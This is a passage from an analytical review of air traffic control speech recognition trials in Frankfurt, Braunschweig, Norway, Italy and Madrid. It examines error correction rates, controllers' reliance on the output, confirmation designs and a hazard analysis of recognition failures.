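Helmke and colleagues consider the missing flight levels the most serious of the remaining errors. In most of the 23 cases in April 2024, the system had shown no level and the simulation pilot had not entered one. In a minority of cases the aircraft was already at the level, so the omission did no harm. A small recognition error could cause a level to be lost, as when a controller said "climb flight level to three eight zero", the recogniser wrote "two" for "to", and the software discarded the resulting level of 2380.

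In five more cases, the simulation pilot entered the wrong level, such as 290 instead of 390. The 28 errors together equal almost a third of the altitude failures, so simulation pilots did no better with altitudes than with the rest.

Altitude errors had also become more common. Only 7 remained in 2023, or 0.6% of entries, while in April 2024 the 23 missing levels alone made up about 1.3%. Simulation pilots may have grown used to seeing the level appear. But April also included 14 runs with very high traffic, while 2023 had none, and people forget more when they are busy.

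The published figures for how many errors remained in the 2023 campaign are inconsistent. About 18% of entries were wrong or missing at first. Helmke and colleagues say that 7% were never corrected, which gives a correction rate of about 61%. Elsewhere they report 55 uncorrected errors, or 5% of the 1,079 entries, which would give a rate of about 72%.

The explanation for the later improvement depends on which figure is right. The system's failures fell only from about 18% to 16.5% of entries, although Helmke and colleagues credit better recognition for the improvement. If 7% is right, most of the improvement came from simulation pilots catching more of the failures. If 55 is right, they caught about the same share in both campaigns, and there was little improvement.

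### Did they trust the system too much?

Helmke and colleagues do not think the simulation pilots missed errors because they trusted the output too much. They base this on the March runs, when the pilots knew that most of the output was unreliable but still left 9% of entries wrong, compared with 4% in April. If too much trust were the cause, one would expect fewer errors in March than in April.

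This argument doesn't account for how many more failures there were to correct in March. If the system failed on half of the entries that month and 9% of all entries stayed wrong, the simulation pilots corrected about 82% of the failures, more than in April, as one would expect if people check more carefully when they distrust a system. But the figure of one half comes from the stricter count of commands. If only a third of the entries failed, the correction rate would be about 73%, the same as in April. The March runs show that simulation pilots made many mistakes even when they didn't trust the system, but they don't rule out misplaced trust as a cause of some of the mistakes in April.

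Runs without speech recognition would help to settle this by showing how many levels simulation pilots forget when they enter everything themselves, but DLR had not yet done any when the paper appeared. Without them, it is also impossible to say how much the system reduced the workload, although the paper calls the reduction dramatic.

### Why they corrected more than the Vienna controllers

Explicit confirmation probably helped with wrong recognitions. In Vienna, a wrong value entered the record if the controller overlooked it, whereas here an overlooked command had no effect, which was correct if nobody had given that command. After each clearance, confirming also brought the simulation pilot to the right strip, where a mistake was easier to see. But one click on the green mark accepted everything recognised for that aircraft, including a wrong level next to a correct frequency.

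The benefit of confirmation is less obvious when the system shows nothing, because there is nothing to confirm. Simulation pilots who expect to click after every clearance may notice when no command appears, but the 23 missing levels show that they often did not. Confirmation also has a drawback, because a correctly recognised command has no effect if the simulation pilot forgets to accept it. The correction counts exclude these lapses because they cover only cases in which the system had failed.

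Lower accuracy may have kept the simulation pilots alert. The system failed on roughly one entry in six, compared with one in thirteen in Vienna, so they were often reminded that it could be wrong. But a higher correction rate is of little benefit if it depends on a worse recogniser. Even after corrections, 4.5% of entries were wrong or missing in April, compared with 3.1% in Vienna.

Simulation pilots also heard each clearance, and normally repeated it, before dealing with the entry, so they could compare what they had heard with the screen. The Vienna controllers were better placed to check, because they had spoken the clearances themselves and knew what they had meant to say. Hearing a clearance also helps little if the pilot can't make out the words. Helmke and colleagues say that new simulation pilots can make out almost no waypoint names without the system and only half of them with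 it. These pilots can hardly reject a wrong waypoint, because the screen is their best source for the name.

The two jobs differed in other ways that could matter just as much. Entering clearances is a simulation pilot's main task, while a controller does it alongside keeping aircraft apart. Controllers could also see when an aircraft failed to turn or climb, and may have repeated the clearance. If the simulation pilot then made the entry within 60 seconds, it counted as a correction even though it was the controller who had noticed the problem.

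The study cannot separate the effect of hearing the clearances from the effect of having to confirm the commands, because all the simulation pilots did both. Accuracy varied only between campaigns, which also had different controllers and different amounts of traffic, and DLR improved the screen each time. The comparison with Vienna has a further weakness, because Ohneiser writes that controllers there had to confirm the values by clicking, whereas the trial's own paper describes the ten-second rule.

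A fair test of explicit confirmation would give the same simulation pilots the same clearances and planted errors twice, once when they had to click to confirm each command and once with automatic acceptance. Both designs exist, and Ohneiser mentions a trial at Frankfurt airport in which the simulator carried out recognised commands unless the simulation pilot vetoed them.

### How far the results apply to airline pilots

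Simulation pilots do not fly aircraft, and those in this study had only a few hours of training. Each answered for several aircraft at once and had to find the right strip as well as the right value. An airline crew listens for its own callsign, and both pilots hear the clearance. The crew also knows its route, so it would probably notice an unexpected waypoint, whereas "ekern" and "mobsa" are equally unfamiliar to a new simulation pilot.

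These differences suggest that airline pilots would catch more wrong waypoints, but other conditions would make checking harder for them. They hear the controller over a noisy radio link and would have to check each recognised clearance while flying the aircraft. The 73% correction rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for the cockpit, or even a lower limit. Only tests with licensed pilots can provide such an estimate.

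## Apron and tower trials: recognised speech that drives other systems

In a trial in Frankfurt airport's apron simulator in summer 2022, recognised taxi clearances immediately changed the routes, stop points and give-way symbols in the ground-control system. In most runs, the simulated aircraft also followed the clearances unless a simulation pilot stepped in. In DLR's experiments with simulation pilots, by contrast, a recognised command had no effect until someone clicked on it. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert et al., 2023) describes the Frankfurt trial and the failure analysis that led to its design. Also in 2022, ten tower controllers in Braunschweig worked with flight strips that speech recognition kept up to date.

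Neither trial produced a correction rate, but both show what can happen when other systems use an entry containing an uncorrected error. The controllers also commented at length on checking.

### From a taxi clearance to a route on the map

The apron is the part of an airport where aircraft park, push back and taxi. Frankfurt's apron controllers guide aircraft between the parking stands and the runways, but they are not responsible for the runways. Their ground-control system shows the aircraft on an airport map and can monitor whether an aircraft keeps to its taxi route, but only if someone has entered the route. Controllers can't watch the traffic while they are entering routes.

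In an example from Kleinert and colleagues, the controller greets Lufthansa 422 and tells it to let an oncoming Air France A321 pass, then continue along taxiways N8 and L and stop before L6. The recogniser makes three mistakes, writing "four to two" for the flight number, "air frans" for the airline and "holding short" for "hold short". The software still extracts the right callsign and five correct commands: a greeting, a give-way instruction, an instruction to continue, a route and a stop point.

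The ground-control system ignores the greeting. The controller gave only the Air France aircraft's airline, type and direction, so the system infers from the traffic on the map that it is AFR2AD. It then draws a give-way symbol between the two aircraft, a route along N8 and L, and a stop symbol before L6.

This step can introduce an error even when the recogniser gets every word right. The Lufthansa pilot can look out of the window to see which aircraft the controller means, but the software has to infer it from positions and flight plans. If it picks the wrong Air France flight, the command still counts as correctly recognised, because the recognition rate covers only what the controller said.

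The controller doesn't have to confirm anything, and there is no waiting period like the ten seconds in Vienna. To correct a wrong route, the controller enters the right one, because undoing a route change had proved ambiguous and had side effects.

An early version of the display listed every recognised command in a table. Controllers found the table distracting, so the researchers removed it from their screens. In the final version, a recognised route looks like one entered by hand, and the system briefly highlights the aircraft to show that speech recognition has changed something. This reduces the need for training, but once the highlight has gone, controllers can't tell from the route whether it was recognised from speech or entered by hand.

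### Filters for impossible commands

Before a command takes effect, software checks it against the rest of the transmission. A controller would not send an aircraft to two parking positions at once, so if the output contains two taxi destinations, the software discards both. It also discards a left turn and a right turn if no other command comes between them. If a pushback and a taxi destination appear together, it discards only the destination, because that is usually the false one.

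The ground-control system then checks the command against the traffic. It verifies that the controller who spoke is responsible for the aircraft, and it ignores commands such as one that would send an arriving aircraft to a runway. When a command fails these checks, the system shows the controller a message. The software can't distinguish a recognition error from a slip by the controller, but the message is useful either way, and a controller who misspoke can correct the clearance by radio.

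These filters turn wrong recognitions into missing ones. When two destinations conflict, they may discard the correct one along with the false one, and the controller then has to notice that no destination has appeared. Kleinert and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this trade-off and point out that a system could reach a 0% error rate by discarding every command.

The filters also catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. If the controller says N8 and the recogniser returns N10, both routes may make sense, in which case the wrong one passes the filters. The remaining errors are therefore likely to be harder for a person to spot than the ones the filters remove.

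### How the Frankfurt trial worked

Fourteen controllers took part over five days, one of them twice. They worked in teams of three, each responsible for the eastern, central or western part of the apron. Each controller had a simulation pilot in another room. Half of the controllers had already tried earlier versions of the system.

Each half-hour run had 106 aircraft, about as many as Frankfurt handled in a full hour at its busiest in 2019. The researchers chose this number to keep the controllers busy and to make up for work the simulator left out, such as towing.

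Each team was scheduled for six runs in an order that changed daily. Speech recognition supported both controllers and simulation pilots in two runs, only the simulation pilots in two, only the controllers in one, and neither group in one. Controllers without it entered their clearances by mouse.

During the runs, the system recognised 88.7% of commands correctly, got 4.3% wrong and missed 7.5%. The paper's conclusion gives a recognition rate of 91.8%, but that figure comes from reprocessing the recordings afterwards. In the simulator, the software had no access to the signal from the controllers' transmit keys, so it estimated from pauses where each transmission began and ended, and sometimes split one in the wrong place. For the second analysis, the researchers divided the recordings correctly.

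The system's targets were to recognise more than 90% of commands and more than 97% of callsigns correctly, and to get fewer than 2% of callsigns wrong. The reprocessed recordings met all three targets, at 91.8%, 97.4% and 1.3%. The output that the controllers worked with met none of them, at 88.7%, 95.2% and 2.3%. An operational system would have the transmit-key signal, so the higher figures are a reasonable forecast of its accuracy, but the controllers' opinions and behaviour relate to the less accurate system.

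The system was weakest on give-way instructions. Even in the reprocessed recordings, it got only 69.6% of 728 right, with 10.2% wrong and 20.3% missing, because controllers phrase them in many different ways. For these instructions, the software may also have to work out which other aircraft the controller means.

### Fewer entries, but no count of corrections

With speech recognition, controllers made less than a sixth as many manual entries, including corrections, and simulation pilots made about 40% as many. Kleinert and colleagues (2023) caution against relying heavily on the controllers' figure, because tests before the trial had shown that controllers skipped some required entries when working by hand and left some errors uncorrected when using speech recognition. These omissions did not directly affect the controllers as long as the simulation pilots followed the spoken clearances.

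A low number of manual entries can therefore mean either that the recogniser made the entries correctly or that controllers left its errors uncorrected. Comparing the entries with the speech, as was done for Vienna, could distinguish the two, but the Frankfurt paper does not include such a comparison.

The simulation pilots' count is more informative, because a missing or wrong entry on their side delayed or misdirected an aircraft. But it can't give a correction rate either, because the pilots also had to click on aircraft to look up information, no matter how well the recogniser worked.

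The controllers' average workload rating fell from 10.2 to 8.0 on a scale from 0 to 20 with speech recognition. Physical demand fell most, from 9.2 to 5.6, while mental demand fell from 12.3 to 10.8. As in Vienna, recognition reduced the work of clicking more than the mental work.

The results of the secondary task support this only weakly. For ten minutes in some runs, controllers played the same colour-word game as in Vienna. Those in the central and western areas gave more correct answers with speech recognition, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the eastern area, the results varied too much to draw a conclusion.

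Controllers also rated their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the traffic was doing and would do next. The average rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 6. They felt less at risk of forgetting something important and had to search for information less often. In the western area, however, they reported focusing on a single problem more often.

Trust averaged 4.6 out of 6 among controllers and 4.5 among simulation pilots. Both groups rated the system's accuracy slightly lower, at 4.3 and 4.2. They answered these questions only once, at the end of the day, so there are no ratings of manual work for comparison. The researchers also doubt that everyone could judge the recogniser separately from the rest of the display, which was partly new to them.

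### What happens if nobody corrects an error

The researchers originally expected some commands to need explicit confirmation. They planned to sort commands by how dangerous an error would be and how well the system recognised them, and to leave the risky ones to the controller. To identify the risky commands, they used a standard method called software failure modes, effects and criticality analysis.

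A team of experts went through the system's functions and asked how each could fail, for instance by acting too late or on the wrong callsign. They checked each failure against 26 common causes. They then gave it three scores on ten-point scales: how severe the effects would be (*S*), how likely it was to occur (*O*), and how likely someone was to detect it in time (*D*, where a high score usually means that detection is unlikely). Analyses of this kind normally multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

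risk priority number = *S* × *O* × *D*

No failure scored high enough to require a countermeasure. The researchers therefore let every command that passed the filters take effect immediately.

Kleinert and colleagues (2023) had not expected this result and attribute it to the setting. Apron controllers are not responsible for runways, where the most severe accidents happen and fast-moving aircraft leave little time to notice a mistake. The simulated ground-control system also had no automatic alarms, so a wrong entry could not distract a controller by triggering a false one.

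The most critical command was a handover to another controller. If the system hands over an aircraft by mistake, it ignores all later commands from the controller who is still talking to that aircraft. The researchers considered a mistaken handover easy to see on the screen and added a one-click button to reverse it.

The researchers also addressed overconfidence, by asking what could happen if an error were never corrected rather than estimating how often controllers would fail to check. This approach is sensible when nobody knows the correction rate, because if an uncorrected error does no serious harm, it matters much less what share of errors controllers catch.

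However, the risk numbers still depend on people noticing errors. For example, a wrong taxi route with invented scores of 3 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 2 for detection would have a risk number of 30. If controllers come to rely on the system and stop looking for errors, the detection score might rise to 8 and the risk number to 120, even though the recogniser has not changed. The trial didn't measure how often controllers detected errors, so its results can't be used to check the experts' scores.

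Another difficulty with the finding that errors are harmless is that taxi routes are entered partly so that the system can monitor whether aircraft follow them. With monitoring, a wrong route can set off a false alarm about an aircraft that is taxiing correctly, so errors do more harm as the entries become more useful. Kleinert and colleagues themselves expect different results for controllers who handle runways or work with automatic alerts.

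### What the controllers said about checking

The controllers' remarks seem to contradict each other. One said that because the recogniser still made mistakes, "you have to check if everything is correct", which left less freedom in timing. This controller also expected the aircraft to light up after each call and wondered what had gone wrong when it didn't. Others said they could always see whether there were errors, and the few that occurred could not have put them in a critical situation.

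Kleinert and colleagues (2023) report that controllers in the early simulations complained of having to wait for the output or feeling inclined to check it every time. At that stage, the system made many more mistakes and could carry out fewer commands. The reassuring remarks come from later runs. The complaints stopped as the error rate fell, which Kleinert and colleagues take as confirmation that the system had become safe.

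It could also mean that controllers had stopped checking every entry. Controllers who check less will complain less about checking and have fewer chances to find errors. The statement that errors were always visible can only refer to errors that the person making it saw.

Another controller described deliberately leaving errors uncorrected: "If something takes too long, you leave it out." The controller considered it good enough if the pilot did the right thing. The controller had checked the aircraft instead of the entry, so this is not automation bias.

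Speech recognition also changed some of the clearances that controllers gave. When controllers had to enter routes by hand, they tended to accept the system's preselected route because changing it took effort. They were more willing to change it, for example to shorten taxiing time, when they only had to say the new route.

### Simulated aircraft that obeyed the recogniser

In four of the six daily runs, speech recognition supported the simulation pilots, and the simulator carried out the recognised commands automatically. If a controller said N8 and the recogniser returned N10, the aircraft turned onto N10 unless the simulation pilot corrected it. A real pilot would have heard N8 and taken it. The controllers noticed this and said the resulting situations would be less critical in real life.

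The simulation therefore exaggerated the immediate effect of an error. It may also have made errors easier to notice, because an aircraft that turns the wrong way stands out more than a wrong line on a map.

The simulation made some recognition errors harder to notice than they would be on a real apron. When both controllers and simulation pilots used speech recognition, the same mistake could put a wrong route on the controller's screen and send the aircraft along it. Because the screen and the traffic then agreed, only the controller's memory of the clearance could reveal the error. On a real apron, the aircraft would follow the spoken clearance and leave the displayed route, which would help the controller notice the error.

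The artefact also affected the comparison with manual entry. In two of the three daily runs in which controllers worked without speech recognition, the recogniser was still driving the aircraft, so a controller could enter the correct route by hand and then see the aircraft take a different one. Dealing with these mismatches may have made manual work seem harder than it is.

The run in which only the controllers had support came closest to real operations, because the simulation pilots entered what they heard. Each day included one such run, and the published averages for workload and situation awareness don't separate it from the other runs.

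### One controller, three airports

The Braunschweig trial took place at DLR in February and March 2022, with five Lithuanian and five Austrian tower controllers. Each worked alone and handled three small simulated airports at once from a remote tower, where controllers see the airfields on monitors instead of through a window. *Understanding Tower Controller Communication for Support in Air Traffic Control Displays*, by Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues, compares this trial with two smaller ones in Norway and Italy. The three trials involved 22 controllers in total.

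After an hour of training, each controller in Braunschweig completed two one-hour runs, one with speech recognition and one without. Half began with recognition. The traffic consisted of 23 flights and three ground vehicles. The controllers had to deal with a bird strike in one run and a sick passenger in the other.

The electronic flight strips had small icons for steps such as start-up, pushback, taxi and take-off. Without speech recognition, controllers tapped the icons with an electronic pen. When recognition was on, the callsign lit up on the strip, often before the controller had finished speaking, and the recognised icons turned dark green. Controllers could correct an icon with the pen. If they did nothing for ten seconds, the icon turned light green and the entry took effect, as in Vienna.

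The icons recorded clearances and could also move an aircraft's strip on the display. For example, when an aircraft received clearance to line up on the runway, its strip moved from the ground section to the runway section. If the system misrecognised or missed a clearance, the strip could therefore be in the wrong place.

With recognition on, the system got 82.9% of commands right and 6.6% wrong. It did better with the Lithuanian controllers (88.0%) than with the Austrians (77.7%). The researchers had 3.6 hours of training speech from this simulator for the Lithuanians, but only 0.9 hours for the Austrians. The computer was also overloaded at times, and the recognition rate rose to 91.8% when the researchers processed the recordings afterwards. Many commands, such as wind information, never appeared on the strips. Ohneiser and colleagues put the live recognition rate at 89.4% for the commands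 that did.

The researchers transcribed all the controllers' speech but published no count of the errors that controllers corrected or left on the strips. They suggest using eye tracking in future trials to find out whether controllers look at the output and how long they take to correct an error.

Comparing controllers' ratings with measured accuracy gives an indirect hint about their reliance on the system. Controllers rated callsign recognition about 9 out of 10, with the Austrians giving it close to the maximum. In the supported runs, the system recognised 94.2% of callsigns correctly, with slightly lower accuracy for the Austrians (93.2%) than for the Lithuanians (95.2%). With about 120 transmissions per controller, the overall error rate amounts to roughly three wrong and four missing callsigns in an hour.

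The controllers may have found seven failures an hour acceptable. They may also have missed some, since a callsign stayed highlighted for only ten seconds and they had three airports to watch. The researchers have no explanation for the mismatch between the failures and the high rating, but it at least shows that a high rating is poor evidence that people have noticed a system's mistakes.

### When checking costs more than typing

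The Braunschweig controllers benefited less from recognition than those in Vienna or Frankfurt, and by some measures it may have made their work harder. They rated their workload on a ten-point scale after each run, and with recognition their average workload was 0.9 points higher and their peak workload 0.7 points higher. Ohneiser and colleagues describe this difference as not significant, but a fuller analysis of the same ratings gives only a 0.1% probability that it arose by chance.

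Ratings taken every five minutes during the runs instead fell slightly, from 2.1 to 2.0 out of 5. In a secondary task, controllers sorted a pack of cards and named the missing ones. This took them an average of 364 seconds with recognition and 395 seconds without, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The low workload is one likely reason for these mixed results, since the system had little work to relieve. Another is that entering a clearance on these strips took only a tap of the pen, which controllers could do while speaking. With recognition, they had to wait for the output and then look at it, which some said slowed them down. Two said a missed command doubled their effort, because they had to notice the omission and then enter the command themselves. Recognition could save much more work in Vienna, where a manual entry with the mouse took more than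 two seconds.

Controllers who find checking slower than typing have a good reason to check less. In the debriefing, the researchers noted that controllers tended to rely on the system too much when it was working well. But all ten controllers were happy with the ten-second rule, and eight said they would accept such a system at their own workplace.

Some controllers also said that they spoke more carefully when the system was on. Ohneiser and colleagues cite the higher recognition rates in those runs as support, and suggest that the mere presence of a recogniser could improve safety by encouraging standard phrases. The detailed figures support only part of this. In the reprocessed recordings, which exclude the effects of the overloaded computer, the word error rate was 4.4% with the system on and 5.7% with it off, so controllers may have pronounced words more clearly. But when the software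 worked from perfect transcripts, it correctly interpreted 96.0% of commands from runs with the system on and 95.9% from runs with it off. That difference should have been larger if controllers had switched to more standard phrases.

Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues (2025), in *Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding*, describe how repeated rounds of adaptation improved the recogniser for this simulator. Fourteen controllers recorded about an hour of speech through a website, for example by responding to pictures of traffic situations. The share of commands recognised rose from 81% in the first simulations to 92%. Ohneiser and colleagues describe the technology as about to enter operations.

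### The exercises in Norway and Italy

The two smaller exercises used less accurate systems. In Asker, Norway, six Hungarian controllers each worked at a single remote tower with a system from Indra Navia and HungaroControl. In Rome, six Italian controllers handled tower and ground traffic at a simulated Sofia airport, using a system from the manufacturer Leonardo.

| Trial | Controllers | Commands right | Commands wrong | Callsigns right | When an entry took effect |
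|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt apron | 14 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 95.2% | Immediately |
| Braunschweig, three remote towers | 10 | 82.9% | 6.6% | 94.2% | After ten seconds, unless changed |
| Asker, remote tower | 6 | 76.0% | Not published | 81.2% | Unless rejected |
| Rome, tower and ground | 6 | 64.6% | 5.1% | 89.8% | Unless corrected |

(The Frankfurt figures cover all runs, and those for Braunschweig cover the runs with recognition, as controllers experienced them.)

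The gap between the systems is probably larger than it appears in the table. In Braunschweig, a command counted as correct only if every part was correct, including any condition. In Asker, conditions did not have to be correct, and in Rome, only the callsign, the type of command and any qualifier did. The Rome system also covered only six types of command.

The Norwegian exercise came closest to measuring reliance directly. A window showed each recognised command with buttons to accept or reject it, and the software recorded the controller's choice. Ohneiser and colleagues don't report the counts, which would need careful interpretation because the controllers often tested the system by deliberately saying a wrong callsign or pronouncing one differently.

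The Hungarian controllers made an observation that didn't come up in Frankfurt. When they entered clearances by hand, they felt that they were checking themselves, and they lost this feeling when the system made the entries. Entering a value does require the controller to think of the clearance a second time. (Their manual runs had taken place earlier and in a different simulator, so this is a comparison from memory.)

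A controller who misspeaks will probably still type the intended value, so manual entry can hide the slip. A recogniser's output reflects what was said, so it can reveal the slip, but only to controllers who read it. The Norwegian group wanted faster output because they didn't want to keep checking the system while they worked, and only a third of them said they could work with it confidently.

In Rome, the system missed about a third of all commands, yet all the controllers rated their situation awareness as high or perfect. Traffic was light, and they could follow it without relying on the system's entries, so their ratings don't show how well they noticed missing entries.

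### Connecting the output to airfield lights

In the Braunschweig debriefing, controllers suggested further uses for recognised commands. One was to switch off a stop bar, a row of red lights showing that pilots must not enter a runway, when the controller clears an aircraft to line up. Another was to control the green taxiway lights that guide a pilot along the cleared route.

Uncorrected errors did little harm in these trials mainly because a wrong route on the controller's screen doesn't change what the pilot hears. Either idea would remove that protection. If the route were also shown in green lights, a pilot cleared via N8 who saw lights leading to N10 might query the difference or might follow the lights. If the system attached a line-up clearance to the wrong aircraft, it could switch off the stop bar in front of a crew not cleared to enter the runway. Designers would need a new failure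 analysis for such uses and would have a much stronger case for requiring explicit confirmation before the lights change.

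## Nothing shown or the wrong thing shown: the Madrid trial and the hazard analysis

In Madrid in November 2021, ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic control provider, tested a system at one extreme of the trade-off between wrong and missing outputs. It highlighted an aircraft only when it had recognised the whole callsign. It never highlighted the wrong aircraft, but in the simulation it left a third of the pilots' callsigns unmarked. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used the Madrid and Vienna trials in their hazard analysis and concluded that neither missing nor wrong outputs significantly affect safety. That conclusion is more convincing for some failures than for others.

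### The Madrid trial

When a pilot calls, the controller has to find the aircraft on the screen before answering. The Madrid system was meant to shorten this search. It processed both sides of the radio traffic, and when it recognised a callsign, it flashed a white circle around that aircraft for five seconds. A separate window listed the controller's recognised commands for reference, but the system entered nothing in the radar labels.

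*Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024) reprints García, Albarrán and colleagues' (2023) paper on the trial. The designers preferred no highlight to a wrong one, because they reasoned that a wrong one could mislead a controller and contribute to an accident. To show a highlight, the software therefore had to transcribe every letter and digit of the callsign and find the result in the sector's flight list, whereas DLR's software picks the nearest match. Requiring the full callsign also excluded the shortened callsigns that pilots and controllers may use after their first contact.

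Two controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked two wide sectors of Madrid airspace over two days. The sectors were in their night-time configuration, in which one person does the work of both the executive controller, who talks to the aircraft, and the planning controller. Two licensed pilots played the crews, and everyone could speak English or Spanish. The traffic came from 67 airlines and included pairs of similar callsigns, such as TAP1135 and TAP1035. Each day was scheduled to have one run without speech recognition and two with it.

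Because so few people took part, the researchers also ran the software on real radio recordings from 2019, which contained 301 callsigns from 29 airlines.

| Source of the speech | Callsigns spoken | Recognised | Share | Wrong highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, controllers | 859 | 721 | 84% | 0 |
| Simulation, pilots | 687 | 457 | 67% | 0 |
| Real recordings, controllers | 143 | 127 | 89% | 0 |
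| Real recordings, pilots | 158 | 77 | 49% | 0 |
| First calls and requests among these | 65 | 38 | 58% | 0 |

(The paper gives 87% for the controllers in the real recordings, but 127 out of 143 is 89%.)

Controllers valued the highlighting of pilots' calls most, but this was the system's least reliable function. On real radio, the system recognised only half of the pilots' callsigns. Recognition was somewhat better when pilots made a first call or a request, perhaps because they speak louder and more slowly when they want the controller's attention.

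The highlights also came late. A callsign at the end of a transmission was highlighted after 0.9 seconds, but one at the beginning took about three seconds. Pilots put their callsign first when they start an exchange, which is when the controller has to find them. The controllers suggested a limit of 1.5 seconds.

The failure rate also varied by airline. In the real recordings, the system recognised all 11 callsigns spoken by Iberia pilots, but only 4 of 14 from Emirates and none of 6 from Aegean. These samples are tiny, but the pattern matters because a controller who sees the circle appear for every Iberia flight may begin to wait for it instead of searching, and lose time whenever an Aegean flight calls.

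Finding no wrong highlights is a strong result, but it does not prove that the rate is zero. With no errors in 1,546 simulated callsigns, the true rate could still be about 0.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and with none in 301 real ones it could be about 1%. The result also depended heavily on the flight list. For example, the recogniser usually turned "triple seven" into "37", but this did no harm as long as no flight on the list had the resulting callsign.

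The zero does not extend to commands either. The validation report on the research project, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023), describes a controller who told Air Transat 452 to start descending to level 210 and to be level by the waypoint AVILA. The window showed the descent to 210, but it also showed a clearance to fly direct to AVILA, which the controller had not given. This was a nuisance in a window used for reference, but a system with pre-filling could have put a false route in the label. The researchers did not measure how often such errors happened, but they found that the system got the type of command right in 89% of cases, the type and values right in 72%, and the type, values and callsign all right in 60%.

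### How much two controllers can show

The two controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the system recognised more callsigns. There was no agreement on how many wrong highlights would be acceptable.

Two people cannot establish what controllers in general want. Even if only 22% of controllers held this view, two picked at random would both hold it about one time in twenty. These two were also volunteers, and they discussed the system together after the runs, so their answers were not independent.

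A more serious weakness is that neither controller had seen a wrong highlight. They had dealt with missing highlights for two days, and a technical fault made the first day worse. The simulator sent one workstation's flight list to both, so the system at the other workstation missed many more callsigns. The researchers repeated a run and discarded the questionnaires from the two affected runs, but according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking the fault had already influenced the controllers' feedback. After the 2019 trial, in which controllers saw many wrong values, the researchers had preferred missing values, so people may object most to the kind of failure they have experienced.

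In the questionnaires, average workload fell from 9.1 to 7.9 on a 20-point scale, and situation awareness rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6. But trust reached only 2.6 out of 6, and the system failed the project's criteria for both trust and accuracy. The SESAR Joint Undertaking rates its confidence in the simulation's quantitative results as low because there were so few runs.

A preference for more highlights also does not show that controllers would notice the wrong ones. The wider project had set a criterion that controllers should detect and correct more than half of the wrong and missing commands, but the Madrid trial did not cover it. The Vienna correction rate was between 39% and 59%, so it may or may not have met the criterion.

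Still, the controllers' request was reasonable, because other systems recognise far more callsigns with few errors. In Vienna, the system recognised 97.8% of controllers' callsigns correctly and got 0.6% wrong. *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition to Reduce Air Traffic Controller Workload*, by Shetty, Helmke and colleagues, reports that 93.8% of callsigns, including those spoken by pilots, were recognised correctly in real recordings from the London approach area. On controllers' speech from Isavia, Iceland's air traffic control provider, their software initially got 6.2% of callsigns wrong, and using surveillance data reduced this to 2.8%.

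At that rate, a controller who spoke the 859 callsigns of the Madrid simulation would have seen about 24 wrong highlights. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stricter rule, because a better recogniser can also reduce both wrong and missing highlights. The Madrid recogniser had to handle two languages and had a word error rate of about 10%, compared with 5.1% on the London recordings and 3.1% in the Vienna simulation.

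### Eight hazards

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues went through each use of speech recognition step by step with experts, asked what could fail, and identified eight hazards. Three controllers, together with designers and safety specialists, then judged the effects of these hazards in a workshop.

| Hazard | Expected effect | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Output arrives late | Controller concentrates on one flight or area until the output appears | Switching recognition off |
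| No highlight after a pilot's call | Controller has to search the screen | Searching, as today |
| No highlight after a controller's call | Negligible | Working as today |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted after a pilot's call | Controller may give the clearance to the wrong aircraft | Confidence threshold, readback, planning controller |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted after a controller's call | Negligible, because the controller is already looking at the right aircraft | Confidence threshold |
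| Command missing | More work and less awareness of the situation | Manual entry |
| Command wrong | Controller has to notice and undo it, which can disrupt other work | Manual correction |
| Command in the wrong aircraft's label | As above, although the pilot still follows the spoken clearance | Tools that compare the flight path with the label |

The workshop used a European scale with five severity classes, four of which limit how often a hazard may occur. A hazard that could lead to an accident must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in a million flight hours for serious incidents, once in 100,000 for major incidents and once in 1,000 for significant incidents. The workshop put all eight hazards in the lowest class, "no immediate effect on safety", which has no limit.

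The accuracy limits therefore come from what controllers need to work well, not from a calculation of accident risk. For controllers' speech, the system should recognise more than 85% of commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong. For pilots' speech, the limits are 75% and 5%. A recognised callsign should be available within one second and the rest within two, and callsigns below a confidence threshold should not light up. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give no value for that threshold.

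In Vienna, the system met both limits for the commands that belong in a label, but its error rate across all commands was 2.8%, slightly above the limit. The Madrid system scored 72% when values were counted, which did not meet the first limit, and nobody tested it against the second.

Controllers in the Vienna trial gave about 456 label commands an hour, so a 2.5% limit would allow about 11 wrong ones. If a controller has 15 aircraft at a time (an invented figure), that is roughly 0.76 wrong commands per flight hour. If the workshop had placed this hazard one class higher, the limit would have been 0.001 per flight hour, and a system that met the accuracy requirement would have exceeded it by a factor of more than 700. The finding that the technology is safe enough depends far more on the workshop's judgement of severity than on the recogniser's accuracy.

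### A wrong label and a wrong highlight

That judgement is easiest to defend for a wrong label, which affects an aircraft only if someone later relies on it. A wrong highlight after a pilot's call appears before the controller has spoken. Suppose the crew of one aircraft asks to climb to level 360 and the system highlights a different one. The controller looks at the highlighted aircraft, sees that the airspace above it is free, and clears that aircraft to climb. Its crew hears its own callsign, reads the clearance back correctly and starts to climb.

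The readback cannot reveal this mistake, because it matches what the controller said. The error might be noticed if the crew questions a climb it did not ask for, or if the crew that did ask calls again. The controller also heard the right callsign on the radio and may well use it in the reply. In that case the right aircraft gets the clearance, but the controller has checked the traffic around the wrong one, and the readback is again correct.

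Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues recognise that a wrong highlight can reinforce a controller's mistaken belief about who is calling and lead to an unintended change of course or level. They still consider this not much different from current practice, in which controllers sometimes enter a clearance in the wrong label. The comparison is weak, because a clearance entered in the wrong label has still been spoken to the right aircraft, whereas a controller misled by the highlight may speak it to the wrong one. A closer parallel is a controller confusing two similar callsigns. This already happens without the software, but the highlight adds a new cause.

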